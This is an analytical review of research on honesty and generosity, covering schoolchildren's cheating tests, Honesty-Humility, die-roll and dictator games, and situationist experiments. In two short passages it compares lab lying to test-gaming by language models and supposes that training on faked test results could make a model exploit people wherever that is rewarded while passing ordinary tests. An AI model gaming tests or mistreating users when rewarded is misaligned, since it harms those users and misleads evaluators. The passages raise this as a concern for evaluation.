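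To test for stealing, Hartshorne and May gave each child a box that contained several puzzles and a dime. The examiner showed the class another puzzle that needed a dime, but did not mention the coins in the boxes or ask anyone to solve it. At the end, the children put their boxes in a large container, so it seemed that nobody could find out who had kept a dime. However, the researchers had numbered the boxes and handed them out by seating plan. They wanted a child who took the money to feel that this was theft and not just cleverness. The test probably did not always achieve this, since some children may have thought that the dime did not belong to anyone because nobody had mentioned it.

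The tests of lying were simpler. The researchers asked children whether they had cheated on the earlier tests, which the researchers already knew. They also asked about everyday good and bad conduct, to catch children who lied to win approval. This second method resembles the impression management scales that psychologists now add to personality questionnaires.

The tests gave children 22 opportunities to cheat in class, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. They also included 46 questions children could answer falsely and three opportunities to steal. The tests mostly covered cheating at school, and Hartshorne and May said they had not measured deception in general.

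### Giving away a pencil case

Hartshorne and May used "service" to mean cooperation and charity, which makes it their nearest equivalent to concern for others. In the clearest of the five service tests, each child received a present from "a friend of the school", a pencil case holding ten articles, including a ruler, a drinking cup and a pencil sharpener. After the children had examined their presents for ten minutes, the teacher told them that the principal had suggested a way to help children at many other schools, who had nothing like this. They could put some or all of the articles into an envelope to give away, but it was quite all right to keep everything. The donations appeared to be anonymous, but the researchers had marked the articles so that they could trace them to the giver.

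Other service tests compared the work children did for themselves with the work they chose to do for others. The researchers gave the full set of service and self-control tests to nearly 900 children in three communities.

The pencil-case test measures how generous children are with a gift they received minutes earlier, just after the principal has recommended giving. Some children probably gave because they felt sorry for others, and some because they usually did what the principal wanted. The test can't distinguish these motives, and giving in this situation is much easier than helping someone when it requires a real sacrifice.

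The self-control tests measured persistence and resistance to temptation. In one, an examiner told an adventure story up to its climax, then handed out the ending printed without spaces between the words and, later, with capital letters scattered through them. The score depended on how long a child kept deciphering it. In another, each child had a small combination safe on the desk, with a penny inside for anyone who could open it. The children were not to touch the safes until they had finished a long series of written tests. The examiner checked the dials six times to see who had touched them early.

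### The doctrine of specificity

The Inquiry's honesty tests correlated with one another at .23 on average, and its service tests at .20. Correlations of this size are typical in personality research, but they mean that a child's result on one test is a poor guide to the same child's result on another. Only about 57 of every 100 children in the more honest half on one test would also be in the more honest half on another.

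This result counted against the virtue lessons in American schools, which assumed that a child could learn honesty in general and apply it everywhere. Hartshorne and May replaced that assumption with what they called the doctrine of specificity, which held that "a child's conduct in any situation is determined more by the circumstances" than by some "mysterious entity residing within the child". They argued that whether a child cheats or gives depends on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and how far the child understands what the act implies. On this view, a boy who keeps his eyes shut during a puzzle has learned how to behave during puzzles, and may have learned something different about homework. Hartshorne and May reached the same conclusion about service, finding no general trait of selfishness or unselfishness.

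In other words, they saw little cross-situational consistency, the psychologists' term for keeping one's rank from one situation to the next. Some of the Inquiry's other findings fit the doctrine awkwardly. Among its main results, Fairchild lists that deception ran in families to about the same extent as eye color, and that children inherited something like a low resistance to temptation. Such strong inheritance would be odd if circumstances almost entirely determined whether a child deceived. Siblings share a home and often a school, so some of the resemblance could come from what they learned there, but a lesson that a child carries from home into a classroom test is already fairly general.

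The doctrine also came only partly from the data. Early in the first volume, Hartshorne and May argued that the old methods of teaching honesty would fail if there were no general trait for them to work on. This may help explain why they treated .23 as close to nothing, though it does not make them wrong. Decades later, the psychologist Walter Mischel used their results in a much broader case against character traits.

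### Adding the tests up

A single act is a poor measure of a lasting tendency. A generous child may keep the whole pencil case because her own pencils are broken, and a habitual cheat may be too tired to cheat. Adding up many measures averages out this chance variation, a method psychologists call aggregation. In *Personality: Nomothetic or Idiographic?* (1981), Rushton, Jackson and Paunonen argued that the Inquiry's results looked so inconsistent largely because readers had focused on correlations between single tests.

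The Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect of adding tests together. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, then:

reliability of the total = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between this total and the total of another *n* tests of the same kind. To derive the formula, suppose that every score has a variance of 1, that a share *r* of this variance reflects a general tendency, and that the rest is peculiar to that test or that day. Across *n* scores, the general part pushes a child's total the same way every time, so its variance grows to *n*² × *r*. The peculiar parts partly cancel out, so their variance grows only to *n* × (1 − *r*). For nine honesty tests with *r* = .23, the general part has a variance of 18.63 and the peculiar parts have a combined variance of 6.93. The reliability is 18.63 divided by the sum of the two, or .73. For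 five service tests with *r* = .20, it is .56.

One honesty test correlates only .23 with another, but the total of nine tests should correlate .73 with the total of nine new ones. At that correlation, about 76 of every 100 children in the more honest half on the first nine tests would also be in the more honest half on the second nine.

Hartshorne and May understood this. They reported the reliability of their combined scores and wanted longer sets of tests, and they suggested adding 24 tests to their five measures of persistence to cover that trait reasonably well. Fairchild quotes a later historian, Craig Cunningham, who accused them of "statistical sleight of hand", but they hid nothing, since anyone can put their averages into the formula. The real disagreement is about whether honesty means what a child does on one occasion or tends to do over many.

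Combining many tests still leaves behavior on a single occasion hard to predict. Even if a researcher knew every child's general honesty perfectly, its correlation with any one test would be only .48, the square root of .23. That is about as strong as the link between height and weight, and many generally honest children would still have peeped at the puzzle. A school that wants to predict whether a pupil will cheat on a particular exam therefore has good reason to consider the exam as well as the pupil.

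Hartshorne and May put the reliability of the whole service battery at no less than .80 and probably .90, which seems to conflict with the .56 calculated above. The two figures probably measure different kinds of reliability. The .56 estimates how well five service tests would predict five different ones. If the higher figure instead estimates how consistently children would score on the same five tests taken again, it also counts habits that are stable but narrow, such as always being generous with pencils. Each test would then need a reliability of only about .64 for the battery to reach .80. In that case, about 20% of the variation on each test would reflect general helpfulness, 44% would reflect stable habits specific to that test, and 36% would be chance. The low correlations would therefore not be mainly due to chance, and specific habits would matter about twice as much as the general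 tendency.

The Inquiry also compared the tests with what people thought of the children. Total service scores correlated at .61 with a child's reputation, which is strong for such different measures. If the five tests counted equally, each one alone would have correlated with reputation at about .37, well above its correlation of .20 with another service test. This is probably because teachers and classmates have watched a child on hundreds of occasions, so a reputation also combines many observations. Reputations are biased by how much people like a child, but that bias could hardly produce this correlation unless better-liked children also scored higher on the tests.

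### How 36 percent can mean the same as .23

In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Burton reanalyzed the Inquiry's honesty tests. According to Fairchild, Burton dropped the tests with a reliability below .70 and found evidence of a general resistance to temptation in the rest. A single factor accounted for 35 to 40 percent of the variance.

That sounds like a refutation of Hartshorne and May, for whom general honesty was barely visible, but it follows almost automatically from correlations like theirs. The first component of a set of tests is the weighted total that captures as much of their variation as possible. When *n* tests all correlate equally, its share of the variance is:

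(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Six tests that correlate at .23 give (1 + 5 × .23) / 6, or 36 percent. The table shows what happens at the same correlation with other numbers of tests:

| Number of tests, each pair correlating at .23 | Reliability of the total | Share of variance on the first component | Share if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .47 | 49% | 33% |
| 6 | .64 | 36% | 17% |
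| 9 | .73 | 32% | 11% |
| 30 | .90 | 26% | 3% |

The children are equally consistent in every row. As the number of tests grows, the total becomes a better measure of general honesty, while the first component's share falls. A writer can therefore use the same thirty tests to make honesty look general, by quoting the total's reliability, or specific, by quoting the first component's share.

Even if the six tests were completely unrelated, the first component would account for 17 percent of the variance, because the six components would share it equally. The 36 percent in this example should therefore be compared with 17 percent, not zero. It is still well above that, and each of the other five components would account for only about 13 percent.

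Burton's cut-off for reliability also allows a rough estimate of how much of the inconsistency was random error. If his figure for six tests was 40 percent, the top of his range, their average correlation would be .28. Dividing by the cut-off of .70 corrects for random error and gives .40. More reliable tests would need a smaller correction, so .40 is close to the highest estimate these numbers allow. Even with perfect measurement, then, children's honesty in one school situation would be only moderately related to their honesty in another. That relation is too strong for Hartshorne and May to dismiss, but much weaker than the consistency most people have in mind when they call a child honest.

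### Whether the honest children gave more away

Consistent honesty and consistent generosity could still be separate traits. In *General and Specific Factors in Character* (1934), Maller, who had studied cooperation as part of the Inquiry, analyzed its scores for honesty, service, self-control and persistence. He found a factor common to all four.

Maller used a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman had developed. If one factor explains all the correlations between four measures, each correlation is the product of the two measures' loadings on that factor. Suppose the loadings are .6 for honesty, .5 for service, .5 for self-control and .4 for persistence. Honesty and service then correlate at .30, and self-control and persistence at .20, which gives a product of .06. Honesty and self-control also correlate at .30, and service and persistence at .20, so this pairing gives the same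 product. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad difference, and with a single factor it should be zero, apart from sampling error.

Now suppose the traits form two separate pairs. Honesty and service correlate at .50, as do self-control and persistence, but every other correlation is .10. The first product is .50 × .50 = .25, and the second is .10 × .10 = .01. The difference of .24 would show that one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

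The method can support a single common factor without showing that honesty and service are closely linked. If service had a loading of only .1 in the first example, it would correlate with honesty at .06, and all the tetrad differences would still be zero. The correlation between total honesty and total service scores therefore matters most. Hartshorne and May tabulated it in their third volume, and Maller also gives it. Fairchild's history leaves it out, and without it we can't tell how strong the link was in these children.

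If honesty and service were the same trait, an honesty test and a service test should correlate at about .21, much as two tests of the same kind do. The total of nine honesty tests should then correlate with the total of five service tests at about .64, falling short of 1 only because of measurement error in both totals. If honesty and service were unrelated, the totals should correlate at about zero. A correlation of .30 between the totals would imply a correlation of about .47 after correcting for measurement error, close to the correlation between Honesty-Humility and empathic concern in adult questionnaires.

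### What else the tests had in common

Maller's factor might be obedience to adults rather than moral goodness. All the tests took place in or around school, and an obedient pupil would do well on most of them. He would keep his eyes shut for the puzzle, leave the safe alone and follow the principal's hint about the pencil case. Two of the Inquiry's findings fit this interpretation. Service was more closely related to school marks than to intelligence, and Hartshorne and May suspected that service in the classroom partly reflected how well a child had adjusted to school. If obedience was what the tests had in common, they would be poor evidence of how a child behaves when an adult asks him to do something cruel.

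The factor could also be a willingness to give up something now. Honest children gave up a better mark, generous ones gave up a pencil sharpener, and those who left the safe alone put off their chance at the penny. This willingness might well be part of both honesty and kindness, but it would also help a selfish child save for a bicycle.

Intelligence is another possible shared cause, though probably a minor one. The Inquiry found a high correlation between intelligence and honesty, but brighter children were only slightly more helpful. If intelligence correlated at .40 with honesty and .10 with service, it would add only .04 to the correlation between honesty and service. Some of the correlation between intelligence and honesty may also have come from the design of the tests. A child with 115 of the 120 words right could use the answer key to correct only five, while a child with 60 right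 could correct 60.

Social background is harder to rule out. Honesty was markedly related to the social and economic level of the home. Service did not simply rise with that level, since children from the middle groups were the most cooperative, followed by the richest and then the poorest. But children enrolled in Sunday school did better on both honesty and service. The lessons may have had little to do with it, since parents who send their children to Sunday school may differ from other parents in many ways. A certain sort of home could be a shared cause of honesty and helpfulness. Whether changing a child's honesty would change their helpfulness, or the reverse, is a separate question. It is closer to the Inquiry's doubts about transfer of training, the idea that a lesson learned in one setting carries over to others.

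Nearly all of the service results come from children in grades five to eight. Hartshorne and May found that whatever consistency these pupils had was already there before the fifth grade and did not materially increase by the eighth. Adults have had longer to form general habits, but also to learn when they can get away with cheating, so they may not be more consistent than children.

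## Cheating tasks and money games with adults

Psychologists mostly study honesty in adults with tasks in which nobody can catch a cheat, and generosity with games about dividing money. People who score high on Honesty-Humility cheat less in the tasks and give more away in the games, which is some support for the claim that honest people are also more caring. But they are no more generous than anyone else when giving costs them nothing, so the trait probably has more to do with not taking advantage of people than with wanting them to do well.

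### How to count liars without catching any

In a die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private and answers one question, such as whether it showed a four. "Yes" earns five euros and "no" earns nothing. Coin-toss tasks work the same way. The researchers never learn what any one person rolled, but a fair die shows a four one time in six, so if 40 people out of 100 say they rolled a four, some of them are almost certainly lying.

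Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, set out the equation that turns this into an estimate. Let *p* be the chance of winning honestly and *d* the share of people who would say "yes" whatever they rolled. Those people always say "yes", and everyone else says it with probability *p*:

share saying "yes" = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*

Solving for *d* gives:

*d* = (share saying "yes" − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

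In one of the reanalyzed studies, 107 people had a 1 in 4 chance of winning, and 50.5% said they had won. That puts *d* at (.505 − .25) / .75, or .34, so about a third of the group were prepared to lie. In another study with the same odds, only 26.3% of 650 people claimed a win, which puts *d* at less than 2%.

Because of this anonymity, a single "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. Suppose 26 people in 100 are prepared to lie and the odds of winning are again 1 in 4. About 44 or 45 people will say "yes". Six or seven of the 26 will have won, so only 19 or 20 of the "yes" answers are lies, and more than half of the people who claim the money are entitled to it. Using the raw answers therefore makes cheating look less closely related to personality than it is. Heck and colleagues correct for this by relating personality to *d* instead.

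The tasks also measure a fairly mild form of dishonesty, a one-word lie that takes money only from a research budget. In this respect, it is more like test-gaming by a language model, which often has no obvious victim either, than like defrauding a customer.

### Who says "yes"

Heck and colleagues combined the raw data from 16 studies, with 5,002 answers from 4,855 people whose average age was 41. They estimate that 26% were prepared to lie, with a plausible range of 19% to 34%.

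Honesty-Humility was by far the best predictor of who would lie. Among people one standard deviation below the average (less honest, by their own account, than about 84% of people), an estimated 38% would lie, compared with 15% of people one standard deviation above it. Heck and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning that the odds of lying roughly halve with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility. Reinhardt, Trnka and Reinhard (2022), in *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*, treat this as equivalent to a correlation of about .30.

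The questionnaire asks people whether they would steal or take bribes, but that overlap can't fully explain why it predicts cheating. Greed avoidance and modesty, the two facets that are not about honesty in the everyday sense, predicted cheating about as well (odds ratios of 0.67 and 0.64) as sincerity and fairness did (0.66 and 0.63). These figures are rough because the short questionnaire has only two or three statements per facet. Still, people who don't care about luxury goods seem less likely to lie about a die roll, perhaps because they want the money less. In half the studies, at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task, and the link was no weaker, so people weren't simply trying to match their earlier answers.

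Other traits added almost nothing beyond Honesty-Humility. The Big Five version of Agreeableness, which includes sympathy and altruism as well as straightforwardness, predicted less cheating on its own (an odds ratio of 0.75). With Honesty-Humility in the model, the odds ratio rose to 0.97, practically no effect. HEXACO Agreeableness had little or no effect even on its own, and for Emotionality, which includes crying when others cry, the data favored no effect by about ten to one. The evidence was also against Heck and colleagues' prediction that people low in both Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness would be especially likely to cheat because they would be both exploitative and impulsive.

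So the kindness these scales measure does not seem to make people more truthful about dice. But Heck and colleagues did not analyze a scale for concern for others by itself. Only five of the studies measured the Big Five, and their 1,650 answers are too few to rule out small effects.

In 2024, a follow-up by Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, *Filling in the missing pieces*, tested more personality scales. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), several Agreeableness scales predicted dishonesty, but none improved the prediction when added to Honesty-Humility, while adding Honesty-Humility to any of them always did. This replicates the earlier result. The follow-up also found that the "dark tetrad" (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) was associated with cheating, almost entirely because of what the four traits have in common, the dark factor D. This finding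 fits the one-trait idea better, because D includes indifference to other people's suffering. But D also includes deceitfulness, which alone might account for the cheating.

### Dividing ten dollars

The usual laboratory measure of giving is the dictator game. One player receives money, say $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. The players usually never meet, so a selfish player has no reason to give anything. Even so, people give away 20% to 30% of the money on average. Up to half keep everything, about a quarter split the money equally, and fewer than 5% give away more than half.

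Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of 51 traits in six games of this general kind. Two of the others are useful for comparison. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The *Supplemental Materials* to the paper give average correlations between each trait and the more generous choice, corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires:

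| Trait | Giving in the dictator game | Offering in the ultimatum game | Accepting in the ultimatum game | Sending in the trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | .26 | .09 | .02 | .11 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | .16 | .08 | .07 | .09 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | .11 | .06 | .12 | .09 |
| Concern for others | .15 | .12 | .07 | .16 |
| Empathy | .15 | .09 | −.01 | .06 |
| Integrity | .02 | −.02 | −.10 | .12 |

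Thielmann and colleagues explain the pattern by what each game lets players do. Honesty-Humility matters most for the dictator, who can exploit someone powerless. It matters nearly as much (.22) for the second player in the trust game, who can keep everything. It matters much less for ultimatum offers, since even a purely selfish player has a reason to offer a decent share if the other can reject it. HEXACO Agreeableness, the tendency not to retaliate, predicts behavior best when a player has to decide whether to accept a low offer. A more recent paper, *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (2024), starts from the same principle, that the features of a situation determine which traits show up in it.

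A scale for honesty and modesty predicts giving better than a scale for concern for others does, which is odd. One explanation is that honesty and generosity come from the same disposition, which the Honesty-Humility questionnaire measures well. Another is that the dictator game mostly tests fairness and has less to do with concern for others. The row for integrity is weak evidence against the first explanation, because integrity scales also measure being principled, yet on average they don't predict giving. But those studies disagreed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from −.46 to .50.

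Hilbig, Glöckner and Zettler (2014), in a paper also called *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, examined why Big Five Agreeableness predicts sharing in some studies but not in others. In two studies and a reanalysis where people's decisions had real consequences, Honesty-Humility consistently predicted sharing. Only some of the content of Agreeableness predicted sharing, and Honesty-Humility already covered that part. Heck and colleagues later found the same result for cheating. Cheating and sharing therefore have at least one predictor in common, which is Honesty-Humility rather than warmth.

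### When generosity is free

In the dictator game, every dollar for the stranger is a dollar less for the giver. A person might give because they want the stranger to have more, or because they would feel greedy keeping it all. These motives predict different choices when giving costs nothing. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) tested this with a second game, called the generosity game. The player always gets $5 and chooses how much the other person gets, from $0 to $10. A player who wants the other person to do well should choose $10, while one who only wants to avoid exploiting anyone has no particular reason to go above $5.

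Each participant played both games in three versions. In the first, the players had no history. In the second, the partner had just spared the participant from getting nothing, and in the third, the partner had just cost the participant a larger payment. The first study had 304 participants, who played for imaginary money. The second had 256, who played for small amounts of real money, at ten cents per point.

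People gave more when giving cost them nothing. In the first study, they chose an average of $6.62 for the other person in the generosity games and $4.70 in the dictator games. Honesty-Humility correlated with giving in all six dictator games across the two studies, at between .12 and .31. In the six generosity games, the correlations ranged from −.08 to −.01. The finding held with both imaginary and real money, so it has replicated once, although the same team did both studies.

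Zhao and colleagues found that this pattern came mainly from people low in Honesty-Humility, who kept more for themselves when they could profit by it. Once their own $5 was safe, they were as generous as anyone else. They were selfish but not spiteful, and they may even have liked the idea of more money being handed out.

This distinction between not exploiting people and wanting them to do well matters for language models. A model usually gives up nothing by answering a user's question helpfully. If training on faked test results made a model more like a person low in Honesty-Humility, it might stay pleasant in ordinary conversation and treat people badly only where doing so was rewarded. Tests that use ordinary requests would then miss this bad treatment.

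The generosity game, however, also puts equality and kindness in conflict, because choosing $10 for the stranger leaves the player $5 behind. A fair-minded person might choose $5 because equal shares seem right, not because they don't care. If enough people high in Honesty-Humility did this, it could cancel out a real tendency among others to be kinder. One result suggests that a preference for equality does affect choices in this game. With real money, women gave more than men in the dictator games (3.79 points against 3.13) but less in the generosity games (6.45 against 7.57). A difference in kindness alone would not easily explain both results, but a stronger preference for equal shares among women could.

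The study also found that, of the two halves of Big Five Agreeableness, politeness predicted larger gifts across the games and compassion did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that money games mostly measure good manners. I find this less convincing than the result for Honesty-Humility because it depends on how one analyzes the data.

In the plain dictator game, compassion predicted giving at least as well as politeness did. Their correlations with giving were .19 and .17 in the first study. In the second, both were .17, so a model that included both would give them equal weight. Politeness was the stronger predictor overall because Zhao and colleagues averaged over all six games, and in the generosity games with real money, compassionate people gave slightly less than others (−.07 to −.14). Politeness had almost no simple correlation with giving in those games (−.01 to .07). Compassionate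 people may have been choosing equal shares, or the games may not have engaged their compassion, since an anonymous stranger about to receive a few cents is not in trouble.

In the same study's questionnaires, Honesty-Humility correlated at .51 and .48 with politeness but only at .24 and .27 with compassion, or about .3 after correcting for measurement error. By this measure, honest people are noticeably more considerate than others but only slightly more compassionate.

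People high in HEXACO Agreeableness gave more in the generosity games when the money was imaginary, but this effect disappeared when the money was real.

### Whether people who cheat once cheat again

A die-roll task that each person does once can't show whether a person cheats consistently. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, gave 63 students, mostly of sport science, three chances to exaggerate their performance for money. In the first task, they looked at 80 pairs of pictures, half of them identical, and said whether they could find a difference in each pair. In the second, they threw balls into a bucket and wrote down their own scores. In the third, they held a chin-up position for as long as they could and reported the time. The students believed they were alone during the last two tasks, but a hidden camera recorded what they did.

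Eight students never cheated, 28 cheated in one task, 17 in two and ten in all three. Leisge and colleagues conclude that the amount of cheating was fairly stable from task to task. They rely on a test that didn't show more than a small amount of variation between tasks, which is weak evidence of stability with only 63 people.

Their own figures allow a better estimate. They put the three tasks on a common scale and calculated how far each person's three scores spread around that person's average. If the tasks correlate with one another at *r*, the expected value of this measure is:

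(2/3) × (1 − *r*)

The average inconsistency between tasks was .50, on a scale where it would be 0 if everyone were perfectly consistent and .67 if the tasks were unrelated. That gives an *r* of about .25, almost the same as the .23 that Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren a century ago.

Whether students cheated at all was even less consistent across tasks. Eighteen students either cheated every time or never did. If cheating in one task had been unrelated to cheating in the others, about 16 would have done so by chance. (The paper's counts by task and by person don't quite agree, but both lead to about 16.) Some of this inconsistency is probably honest error, because a single mistaken "yes" to one of 40 identical pairs counted as cheating.

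Honesty-Humility did not predict cheating in this study. The sample was small, but the effect that Heck and colleagues found still lies outside the study's margin of error, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Honest mistakes may again be part of the reason. Students who gave too-good-to-be-true answers on a social desirability scale exaggerated more, whereas other research has found that such people cheat less. This finding would need to be tested in a larger sample.

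*Memory-Based Deception Detection* also reports no significant difference in Honesty-Humility between people who cheated and people who played fairly. However, 75% of the participants cheated, and personality can make less difference when a situation tempts most people into cheating.

The best evidence for a link between cheating in the laboratory and in ordinary life comes from fare-dodging. For *Can Cheating in the Lab Predict Fraud in Real Settings?*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval recruited passengers in a large French city as they got off public transport. They measured dishonesty on the journey in two ways, one of which was to ask the passengers. The published version, *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, reports that passengers who were dishonest in the laboratory tasks also tended to be dishonest about fares. This is a stricter test than comparing two laboratory tasks, because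 the passengers had chosen whether to pay before they knew about any experiment. However, fare-dodgers who had just been fined were more honest in the laboratory than other fare-dodgers, except when the task came with a description of a real-life context. So part of what the tasks measure is probably the effect of recent experience, not a lasting trait.

Reinhardt and colleagues asked 311 German university students which of 39 kinds of academic cheating they had ever done, including copying in exams and inventing medical excuses. Students high in Honesty-Humility admitted to less cheating, but the study relies on self-reports for both the trait and the cheating.

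Behavior in money games is more consistent than this. According to Thielmann and colleagues, people's choices correlate at about .70 to .80 when they play the same game on different occasions, and at about .40 across different games. The schoolchildren's service tests showed a similar gap, and the children seemed to have stable habits specific to each test.

We can use these numbers to check roughly whether honesty and generosity are the same trait. If they are, cheating should predict giving about as well as one cheating task predicts another and one game predicts another. Those correlations are .25 and .40, so cheating and giving should correlate at about .32 (the square root of their product), with cheats giving less. If cheating and giving share only Honesty-Humility, the expected correlation is the product of their correlations with it, .30 times .26, or about .08. Knowing whether someone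 lied about a die would then barely help predict how much they would give to a stranger. The true correlation could well be higher, because cheating and giving may share other causes. Measuring both in the same people would be a much better test than this calculation, which relies on one small study for the consistency of cheating.

### Lies that help someone else

In the experiments described so far, the honest choice was also the unselfish one. Other experiments separate the two by letting people tell lies that help someone else. In *White Lies* (2012), Erat and Gneezy used a game in which one player, the sender, knows the result of a die roll and sends a message about it to another, the receiver, who then has to name the result. Both players' earnings depend on whether the receiver names it correctly, and the experimenters can set the payments so that a false message helps the sender,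 the receiver or both. Some people lied to help the receiver at a cost to themselves. Many others told the truth even when a lie would have earned both players more. They can't have been trying to benefit anyone, so they must have disliked lying for its own sake. This is good evidence that honesty is not merely a by-product of caring about others.

In *Are Liars Ethical?* (2014), Levine and Schweitzer found that participants judged people who told lies that helped someone to be more moral than people who told truths that hurt someone. The study measured judgments, and people who admire a kind lie might not tell one. But it shows that people readily distinguish honesty from kindness, and that many rank kindness higher when they have to choose.

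Ścigała, Schild and Zettler (2020), in *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, asked whether people high in Honesty-Humility would lie to avoid letting down someone who had trusted them. They called this "trustworthy dishonesty". In their game, the first player has £10 and passes either £1 or all £10 to the participant, and the experimenters triple it. The participant then rolls a die on an outside website and reports the number, which decides how to divide the money. Here is the division when the first player has passed everything:

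| Reported number | First player gets | Participant gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30 | £0 |
| 2 | £24 | £6 |
| 3 | £18 | £12 |
| 4 | £12 | £18 |
| 5 | £6 | £24 |
| 6 | £0 | £30 |

A participant who rolls a six has to choose between lying and taking everything from someone who trusted them completely. As in other die-roll tasks, the researchers can't see who lies, so they check whether a group reports fewer sixes than they would expect by chance.

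The first study had 1,713 participants in Britain. Among those who scored in the top tenth on Honesty-Humility and whose partner had passed the full £10, an estimated 57% of those who rolled a six reported something else. This group also reported more fours than expected by chance. When the partner had passed only £1, there was no sign of missing sixes. The 57% estimate is based on only about 85 people, who should have rolled about 14 sixes but reported about 6. Its plausible range is wide, from 22% to 86%.

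The second and third studies used only the version with full trust. In the second, with 2,230 Americans from a different recruitment website, the most honest tenth reported too few ones and twos rather than too few sixes, which suggests that some of them lied for their own benefit. In the third, with 3,137 people in Britain, the original effect appeared again at about half the size. An estimated 28% of sixes were missing among the most honest tenth, compared with 5% among the least honest tenth.

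So the finding replicated once and failed to replicate once. Ścigała and colleagues suggest that selfish lying was so common in the American sample that it hid the generous kind, which is possible but untested. They also chose to compare the top and bottom tenths after looking at the data, and in the third study the shortage of sixes did not appear when they used the top quarter or the top half. They call their conclusions preliminary.

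The third study also suggests a different reading of the effect. The most honest participants reported too few sixes and too few twos, and too many threes and fours, so they seem to have moved the result toward the middle from both directions. A preference for equal shares explains both shifts. A wish to repay trust would explain only the missing sixes, since reporting a two would have given the trusting partner £24. A preference for equal shares would also explain why Honesty-Humility predicts giving in the dictator game but not in the generosity game. If this is right, people at the top of the scale care enough about fair outcomes to lie for them occasionally, so "honest" is not quite the right word for what the scale measures.

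Across all three studies, though, people with higher Honesty-Humility generally reported lower numbers, and so left more money for their partner. At most a small minority lied for the sake of fairness.

Personal loyalty seems to be a weaker reason for lying than researchers once thought. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* describes seven preregistered studies, with 7,566 participants in three countries, which tested whether commitment to another person makes people more willing to lie. The studies found almost no effect (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations), even though they used several of the tasks that had shown one in earlier research. The earlier findings may be misleading because studies with positive results are easier to publish.

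In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, people cheated more when their reported rolls could also earn money for charity at no cost to themselves. In a model that included all the moral values measured by a questionnaire, people who cared more about avoiding harm cheated less, as the one-trait idea predicts. People who were more comfortable with inequality also cheated less, which the idea doesn't predict, and none of the simple correlations between values and cheating held up after the researchers corrected for the number they had tested. The effect of the charity is easier to interpret. For some people, the chance to do good was a reason to lie, or at least an excuse, so the relationship between honesty and kindness will depend partly on who gains from the lie.

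## Experiments on the power of the situation, and the dispute over character

Situationism is the view that circumstances explain conduct better than broad character traits do. Its supporters rely on experiments in which a small change, such as being late for an appointment, made far fewer people help a stranger. Some philosophers have concluded that hardly anyone is honest or compassionate in general, and that a person can have one good trait without the others. The experiments do show that small pressures can easily stop people from acting kindly. But researchers observed each person only once, so the experiments can't show whether people who are kinder than others in one situation are also kinder in the next.

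### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973) based the experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan stops. Students at Princeton Theological Seminary prepared a short talk in one building, either on the parable or on which jobs suit seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the researchers and noted what the student did.

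An assistant's parting words made each student more or less hurried. The published percentages and totals imply these numbers:

| What the assistant said (paraphrased) | Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|---|
| They need a few more minutes, but you may as well go over | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| They're ready for you, so please go now | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| You're late, so you'd better hurry | 10 | 1 (10%) |

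The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference. Among students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. With only 40 students, the true effect could have been anything from a slight fall in helping to a rise of about 50 percentage points, so the result does not show that thinking about the parable has no effect.

The students had also filled in questionnaires about whether they saw religion as a means to other things, an end in itself or a search for meaning. None of these measures predicted who helped. This is weak evidence that character made no difference, because none of the scales measured compassion, and a study of 40 people would miss a real correlation of .20 about three times in four.

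It is also unclear whether the students who walked past were unkind. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned the man as possibly needing help, but some had not realized this as they passed him. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had decided not to stop and felt bad about it. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, and suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" explains why they did not stop. Helping the man would have meant letting the experimenter down, so a reliable student could have looked heartless.

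### A coin in a phone booth

The philosopher John Doris has made the fullest case for situationism in ethics. His paper *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) begins with an experiment by Isen and Levin (1972), who left a dime in the coin return of some public phones but not others. As each caller left, a woman working for the researchers dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. She was helped by 14 of the 16 people who had found a dime and one of the 25 who had not.

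That is a correlation of about .85, nearly twice as strong as the link between height and weight. It is hard to believe that ten cents matters so much, and later studies give good reason for doubt. Blevins and Murphy repeated the phone-booth experiment in 1974 and found no effect. In a 1975 follow-up, Levin and Isen tested whether people would mail an apparently lost letter. According to FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a database of replications, Weyant and Clark (1976) found that people who found a dime mailed the letter no more often than anyone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* notes the mixed record and quotes Doris's answer that the results taken together still fit an established pattern.

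The seminary study has a thinner replication record. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, which lists attempts to repeat the decade's findings, has no entry for this study. Attempts may still exist, since the list also omits the 1974 phone-booth experiment.

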